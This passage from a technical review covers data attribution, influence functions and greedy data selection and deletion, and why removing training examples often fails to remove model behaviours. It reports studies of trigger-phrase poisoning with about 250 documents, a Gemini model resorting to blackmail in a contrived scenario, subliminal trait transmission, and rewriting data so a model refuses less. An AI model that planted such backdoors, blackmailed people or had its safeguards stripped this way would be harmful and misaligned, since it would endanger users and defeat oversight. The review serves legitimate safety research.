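The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues found that as models got larger, the loss dropped suddenly on some words but gradually on most. They suggest that predicting most words takes several skills. They compared model sizes rather than amounts of data, so their results don't directly show how many examples a skill requires. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the same theory to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique data. It assumes that repeating a corpus doesn't supply the rare skills missing from it.

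Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, prove that common scaling laws are submodular functions of the training set. For a fixed model size, such a law gives a dataset of n examples the value

c − b n^(−β),

where b, c and β are positive constants. Each additional example adds less, so the formula has diminishing returns. But this is a property of the formula, which gives any two datasets of the same size the same value. It can't represent duplicates or complementary examples.

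Their own experiments show that this leaves out a lot. On ImageNet, they trained models on subsets of equal size with equal numbers of images per class, and accuracy still ranged smoothly from good to bad. Small, well-chosen subsets beat large, badly chosen ones at every training budget. But random subsets of the same size all performed about equally well. A learning curve measured on random subsets therefore describes typical subsets, not the unusual ones that greedy selection is meant to find.

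Of the six objectives compared, facility location best predicted which subsets would train good models. This supports using it for images, but none of the six was designed to reward complementary examples.

A more direct test of submodularity is to compare the gain from adding the same example to a small training set and to a larger set that contains the small one. However, no number of these comparisons on a sample can prove that submodularity holds for the whole pool.

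### Thresholds in language models

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found sharp thresholds when they mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text. Recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%. They found similar jumps when teaching models to calculate the slope of a line.

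Even with longer training, the smaller model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of the text, though it had seen each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. They argue that using this capacity for web text reduces the loss more than using it for biographies, until the biographies become common enough.

The remedy was to drop some of the biographies at random. The rest then appeared more often in the training text, and the models memorised more biographies in total, so the number of facts learned isn't monotone in the training data.

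For deliberately planted behaviour, the number of documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents could make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 could not. The number needed was nearly constant, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

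One possible reason for the difference is that all the poisoned documents teach the same behaviour, whereas the biographies contain separate facts that compete for capacity.

### Judging documents one at a time

Thresholds make the value of a single document misleading. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears only if the training data contains at least 200 poisoned documents. (The real threshold may be less sharp, since the pretraining experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500.) The measured effect of one document then depends almost entirely on how many others are present:

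| Poisoned documents in the training data | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|
| 100 | none, because the behaviour is absent anyway |
| 200 | the behaviour disappears |
| 250 | none, because 249 are still enough |

With 250 documents, each document has a leave-one-out score of zero, although together they cause the whole behaviour. With 200, leave-one-out scoring gives each document full responsibility for it. Shapley scores divide the effect equally in both cases, so each document gets 0.4% or 0.5% respectively, which may be too small to distinguish from the noise between training runs.

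A document that has no effect on its own may therefore still be unsafe. A filter that reads the documents might still recognise the trigger or the gibberish, because it doesn't depend on measuring how each document affects training. A developer who does measure training effects can test groups of similar documents together.

If a model needs 50 examples before it learns to handle a rare emergency, greedy selection will measure no benefit from the first and may use its budget on other data. Treating the 50 examples as one item lets greedy selection measure their joint benefit, but somebody first has to recognise that they belong together.

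## Removing the examples behind an unwanted behaviour

If a model has learned an unwanted behaviour, such as blackmail, developers can look for the training examples responsible, delete them and retrain the model. The greedy method deletes up to k examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal weakens the behaviour most. But the guarantee for adding examples doesn't carry over to deleting them.

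### Diminishing returns become increasing returns

Let V be the full training set and b(T) the strength of the behaviour after training on T. Deleting a set R weakens the behaviour by r(R) = b(V) − b(V − R). The effect of deleting one more example, x, is

r(R + x) − r(R) = b(V − R) − b(V − R − x).

The right-hand side is the marginal gain from adding x to V − R − x. That set shrinks as R grows, so if b is submodular, the effect of deleting x never decreases. The objective r is therefore supermodular, and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

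Suppose five examples each teach a chatbot to insult customers, and any one of them is enough:

| Examples deleted | Behaviour | Effect of the latest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | present | – |
| 1 to 4 | present | none |
| 5 | gone | all of it |

If the training set also has 1,000 harmless examples, greedy deletion starts with 1,005 tied candidates. With a budget of five deletions, it succeeds only if its first four random picks are all among the five bad examples, and the chance of that is about one in 8 billion.

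Bai and Bilmes's bound for supermodular objectives still applies if adding examples never weakens the behaviour. Under their definition, the supermodular curvature of the reduction r equals the ordinary curvature c of the behaviour's strength b, so greedy deletion achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best possible reduction. If the training set contains exact copies of an example that teaches the behaviour, then c = 1 and greedy deletion has no guarantee, though greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee.

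The reversal helps when the examples are complementary, because deleting one of them can then be enough to remove the behaviour.

Deleting the wrong examples can also make a behaviour stronger. In *Concept Influence*, researchers at FAR.AI trained models on a dataset of insecure code. Models trained on the full dataset had "evil" scores of roughly 1%, while models trained on only the examples ranked as most influential had scores of around 10%, so the rest of the data had been suppressing the behaviour.

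### Influence functions

Greedy deletion requires the leave-one-out effect of each remaining example. *Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate these effects from a single trained model.

When training has reached a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Deleting example i upsets this balance, and retraining moves the parameters until the remaining gradients cancel again. With n examples, the parameters move by about

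(1/n) H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_i is the example's gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The inverse makes the parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the behaviour's strength gives the estimated change in the behaviour.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter and predicts the average of its training data. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts 4. The estimated effect of deleting the 10 is (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5. The average of the other three is 2, so the real effect is −2.

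The usual estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the individual estimates. This makes the objective modular, so greedy deletion becomes top-k selection.

### Three errors in linear regression

In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied how to find the k training examples whose removal most changes a chosen prediction. They used the exact formula for the effect of any deletion in linear regression to identify three ways ranking examples by influence fails.

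The first error comes from ignoring *leverage*, a number h between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example's own answer determines the model's prediction for it. The true effect of deleting an example is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h. In the example above, every data point has leverage 1/4, so an estimate of −1.5 corresponds to a true effect of −1.5/0.75 = −2. Unusual examples tend to have high leverage, so their estimates are the furthest off. An example with an estimate of 4 and leverage of 0.6 has a true effect of 10, while one with an estimate of 5 and leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of about 5.6.

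Correcting for leverage is easy in linear regression, but a ranking by exact individual effects can still fail because of *amplification*. Suppose the data contain c copies of an example, each with leverage h and influence estimate v. Deleting one copy has an effect of v/(1 − h), and deleting all of them has an effect of cv/(1 − ch). The ratio is

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

For ten copies with leverage 0.09, this is 10 × 0.91/0.1 = 91. Adding up the individual effects would predict 10. The same formula gives the effect of deleting only some of the copies:

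| Copies deleted | Effect, relative to deleting one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 43 |
| 10 | 91 |

The last deletion does more than the first nine combined, because until then the remaining copies keep pulling the line towards the same answer.

The opposite error is *cancellation*, where deleting two examples does less than deleting one of them. Suppose a developer fits a line to the points (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −2), and wants to raise the prediction at x = 0.5.

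| Points deleted | Prediction at 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.70 | – |
| x = −2 | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| x = 2 | 0.05 | +0.75 |
| x = −2 and x = 2 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| x = 1 and x = 2 | 0.42 | +1.12 |

Only the points at −2 and 2 raise the prediction when deleted individually, so a fixed ranking selects both. But once the point at 2 is gone, the low point at −2 tilts the line upwards to the right, which helps raise the prediction.

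### What re-estimating after each deletion repairs

A natural remedy is to refit the model after each deletion and recompute all the effects. In the example, refitting after deleting the point at 2 shows that deleting the point at −2 next would lower the prediction by 0.05, while deleting the point at 1 would raise it by 0.37. The point at 1 belongs to the best pair, although the fixed ranking put it last.

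Hu and colleagues prove that, in their cancellation setting, re-estimating finds the best pair if that pair includes the single most influential example. Re-estimating also beat the fixed ranking in all their experiments on real data, including one with a small neural network trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. In that experiment, they deleted up to 50 training examples for each of 50 test images. This took about 28 hours, even though they deleted five examples at a time and continued training from the previous parameters.

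Re-estimating effects after each deletion does not fix amplification. If each of the ten copies has a small effect alone, the greedy method first deletes some other example with a larger effect, and later steps can't restore it. With the five examples that each suffice, the estimated effect of deleting any one of them stays at zero until only one is left.

Hu and colleagues also argue that deletion effects in linear regression are unlikely to be submodular. They analyse an approximation that includes pairwise effects and show that, if the errors are independent and symmetric, its chance of being submodular is at most 1 in 2^(n/2) for an even number n of examples. With 20 examples, the chance is below 0.1%.

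### Adding a term for pairs

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples. Let f be a loss that the developer wants to reduce, u_i = H⁻¹g_i, and u_S the sum of u_i over a group S. The estimated change in f from deleting S is

(1/n) ∇f · u_S + (1/2n²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S,

where ∇f is the gradient of f and H_f is its matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the ordinary sum of influences. The second contains an interaction u_aᵀ H_f u_b for every pair of examples a and b. For adding examples instead of deleting them, the first term changes sign and the second stays the same.

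Suppose a model has one parameter θ, currently 0, and the target loss is (θ − 1)². Two near-copies of a training example would each move θ by 0.5 if added. The ordinary estimate of the loss reduction is 1 for each copy, or 2 in total, although the loss is only 1 to begin with. With the new term, the estimates are 0.75 for the first copy and 0.25 for the second, which match the true reductions.

For a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, two similar inputs with the same label have a positive interaction, so adding both is partly redundant. If their labels differ, the interaction is negative and the examples are complementary.

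Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. For each combination, they separately deleted 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 examples per group, and checked whether the estimates ranked the groups in the same order as retraining did. The new term improved the rank correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. They chose groups of similar examples because ordinary influence estimates are known to fail on them, so the improvement may be smaller for more varied groups.

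The new term doesn't correct for leverage, because it still adds up the individual parameter shifts. In Hu and colleagues' setting, the target is a linear function of the parameters, so H_f is zero and the estimate is the ordinary sum. For the ten copies above, that sum is 10v, while the true effect is 100v. The method also relies on how the target changes near the current parameters. If a behaviour is so firmly established that small parameter changes don't affect it, both terms will be close to zero.

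### Greedy selection with the pairwise term

Heo and colleagues then used their estimate to add data greedily. Each candidate's score is its own estimated benefit minus its overlap with the examples already selected. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them:

| Selection method | Average score | GPU-hours for selection |
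|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | – |
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 | 31 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 61.1 | 23 |
| NV-Embed similarity | 61.8 | 109 |
| Greedy with pairwise term | 66.9 | 31 |

The second and last rows use the same gradients, so the difference of more than nine points comes from accounting for interactions. The greedy loop itself took about 50 seconds per task. RDS+ scored higher on grade-school mathematics, 58.4 against 52.7.

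Heo and colleagues say that their greedy method has no formal guarantee. Complementary pairs of examples make the objective non-submodular, and enough overlap between examples can lower its value. The method also estimates the effect of adding examples to an existing training set, while the final models were trained only on the selected examples. The experiment is good evidence that the method can choose useful data, but it didn't test whether the method can find and remove the causes of an unwanted behaviour.

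### Filters that failed on Gemini

According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on example responses together, not from later reinforcement learning. Removing bad responses from the fine-tuning data often works poorly, even though this finding suggests it should be an effective remedy.

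Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, investigated three traits:

- *Negative emotion*: how distressed the model sounds when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- *Date confusion*: how often the model doubts that it is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- *Blackmail*: how often the model resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.

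The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that lacks these traits. They kept the prompts fixed and changed the *teacher*, the model that wrote the responses. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the researchers used the Olmo data's original responses, which other models had written. Negative emotion instead fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

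They then looked for small groups of prompts responsible for the first two traits. For date confusion, they took the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they took the 540 for which either response involved roleplay. The results had the same pattern for both traits:

| Responses in the small group | Responses to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
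| Gemini | Gemini | present |
| Gemini | Olmo data | present |
| Olmo data | Gemini | absent |
| group deleted | Gemini | present |

Switching the teacher on 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

Redundancy can explain why deletion failed. Gemini's responses to the small group of prompts were enough to produce the trait, and so were its responses to the other prompts, so a developer would have to delete both sets. The examples behind blackmail were especially redundant, since nearly every group of Gemini responses the researchers tested increased it, including the responses to just 89 prompts.

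But redundancy can't explain why switching worked. The last two rows use the same Gemini responses to the other prompts. Training on these produced the trait when the small group was missing, but not when the Olmo responses were added. The Olmo responses must have counteracted the trait, so its strength isn't monotone in the training data. For date confusion, they probably did this by showing the model how to discuss dates without doubting them.

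### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Other experiments have found the same difference between deleting and replacing. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines unanswerable questions. On four open models, deleting these examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their responses had strong effects in both directions.

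They also tested refusals of harmful requests on a model with 7 billion parameters. The original model scored 84.1% on the HarmBench safety test. Deleting the examples that influence functions ranked as most helpful for refusal lowered the score to 82.5%, while deleting random examples lowered it to 80.6%. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% when they rewrote random examples. The influence scores had therefore found examples that affected refusal, even though deleting them barely changed the score.

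Rewriting the selected responses to encourage refusal raised the HarmBench score to 85.9%, but it also worsened over-refusal, as measured by XSTest, where the score fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

Filtering can also fail to remove ordinary behaviours. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried several ways of finding the examples in Olmo's fine-tuning data that were responsible for a behaviour. Deleting the examples they found had little effect on most of the behaviours they studied, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid.

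### Which explanations involve redundancy

Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filters fail. Redundancy could play a part in four of them:

| Possible reason | Could redundancy explain the failure? | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Yes, if the mild examples are enough to teach it | Consistent with the failed deletions |
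| The remaining responses still suggest an assistant with the trait | Yes, if any large enough part of the data does so | Mild support, because date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses |
| *Subliminal learning*: responses pass on the trait even when their content is unrelated to it | Yes, if most responses carry it | Against, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
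| Fine-tuning tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts the character it associates with Gemini from pretraining | Partly, because many examples may identify it as Gemini, but the trait itself comes from pretraining | Against a simple version, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The fine-tuning prompts don't determine how to behave in the test situation | No, because no example teaches the trait | Possible for negative emotion |
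| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the response | No, the difficulty is finding them | Against for date confusion and blackmail, because changing only the responses removed them |
| Pretraining fixed the trait | No, because fine-tuning data would make no difference | Against for date confusion and blackmail, for the same reason |

The experiments don't distinguish between the first two reasons. If mild examples are responsible, a stricter filter might catch them, but if the behaviour comes from the kind of assistant that the responses as a whole suggest, a developer might have to delete most of the data.

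The evidence against subliminal learning is also incomplete. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that the effect is established only when teacher and student are the same model, and that results for different models are mixed. Where the effect occurs, filtering by content is not enough, because a preference for an animal spread through paraphrases of unrelated text, and even through text that contradicted it.

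*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that influence estimates did not reliably filter out the trait, even though they don't depend on recognising it in the text. Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples. In controlled tests that varied one property of the training text at a time, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that repeating information made it harder to trace a model's outputs to their sources.
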